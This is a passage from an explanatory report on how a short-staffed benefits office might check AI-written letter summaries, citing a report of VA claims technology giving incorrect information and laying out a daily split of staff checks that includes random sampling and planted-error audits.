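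Experienced staff also notice faults that nobody has thought to test for. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that a member of Congress, Nikki Budzinski, said some Department of Veterans Affairs employees had found claims technology producing incorrect information. This account is second-hand and gives no error rate, but agencies lose this kind of warning when the people who know the work leave.

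Suppose cuts leave the benefits office with 30 staff hours a day for comparing summaries with letters. At five minutes per letter, staff can check 360 of the 4,000 letters. The office might begin with this split.

| Checks a day | Letters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | Those with the lowest confidence scores, and any that mention eviction or danger | Correct mistakes where they are most likely or most harmful |
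| 72 | A random sample of the rest | Estimate how many confident mistakes the tool makes |
| 24 | Letters that a second caseworker reads blind | Find out how far the summaries sway decisions |
| 24 | Old letters with planted errors | Measure how many mistakes reviewers catch |

After a month, the office could use the results to decide where to move the hours. If reviewers found as many mistakes per hundred letters in the random sample as in the low-scoring group, the scores would not be helping, and the office could choose letters by subject instead. If reviewers were missing half of the planted errors, the office would do better to check fewer letters and spend ten minutes on each than to add more checks at the same speed.
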